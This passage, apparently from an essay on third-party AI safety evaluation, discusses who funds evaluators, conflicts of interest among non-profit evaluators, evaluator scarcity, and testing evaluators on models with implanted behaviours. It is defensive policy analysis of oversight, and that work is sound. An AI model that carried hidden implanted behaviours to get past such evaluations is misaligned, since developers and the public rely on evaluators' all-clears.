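Anthropic will pay for the evaluation directly. According to Stanciuc, Anthropic admits that pooled or government funding would be better but says neither exists yet. The AI Evaluator Forum letter calls for funding that evaluators can count on even after an unflattering report. A long contract that Anthropic couldn't easily cancel would help.

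Non-profit evaluators have conflicts of interest too. Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* that many of the Forum's twelve member organisations depend on charities funded by investors in AI companies, and that staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. The head of one member, for example, used to advise OpenAI. Bak-Coleman applies METR's own test for a conflict, which is whether a reasonable outsider who knew the details would trust an assessment materially less, and compares the arrangement to the owners of oil companies funding the groups that inspect those companies.

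This weakens the case for automatically preferring a non-profit to Accenture, but it doesn't show that their conflicts are equally serious. A client can respond to a bad report by buying less from the evaluator's parent company. A donor with shares in an AI company is less directly connected to any particular report, although a shared outlook among donors and staff could influence what evaluators look for. Bak-Coleman gives evidence about these relationships and how the public will see them, but doesn't report that any evaluator distorted its results.

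Commercial pressure would affect all three of Faculty's tasks, including the ones it has experience with. As with other evaluators, its reports of weaknesses require less trust than its all-clears, and reports of good alignment need the most support. Anthropic already has models with implanted behaviours, so Faculty could show its skill by finding those behaviours. A third party should choose the models, because Anthropic has an interest in its evaluator passing.

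### Are evaluators too scarce for this?

One practical objection to requiring a track record in every domain is that there are too few evaluators. Taken literally, the requirement would also prevent anyone from doing a first evaluation. Thurnherr and colleagues want organisations that develop evaluations to have specialist expertise, but note that those with the resources can build it over time. When a risk could cause harm soon and no adequate tests exist, they think speed matters relatively more and whoever can develop a test fastest should do it.

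The shortage of evaluators may be less severe in some domains than the few well-known names suggest. When the British government sought a partner to help AISI evaluate cyber and autonomous abilities, under a contract worth up to £5 million, it received 18 bids, 13 of them from small or medium-sized organisations, according to DSIT's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025). Money evidently attracts organisations that are willing to try, but we don't know how many of these bidders could have done the work well, and a similar contract in virology might attract far fewer.

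A shortage of evaluators is a good reason to hire a newcomer, but it doesn't make the newcomer's all-clear more accurate. Suppose the only available evaluator would detect just 30 per cent of dangerous models, and everything else is as in the earlier example. A developer that understood this would release the model with safeguards whatever the evaluator reported, at an expected cost of $35 million, so it would lose only the price of the test. A developer that trusted the evaluator as if it had a proven record would hold the model back after an alarm and release it without safeguards after an all-clear, at an expected cost of $47 million, which is worse than having no test.

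Substitutes for a track record also take up the time of scarce experts, but evaluators can share much of the work. One organiser could build a set of altered models for persuasion and use it to check every evaluator that enters the domain, as long as nobody leaks which models are which. If that would take too long, a developer can act on the new evaluator's warnings immediately and keep its own safeguards in place until a second team has tried to find what the new evaluator missed.
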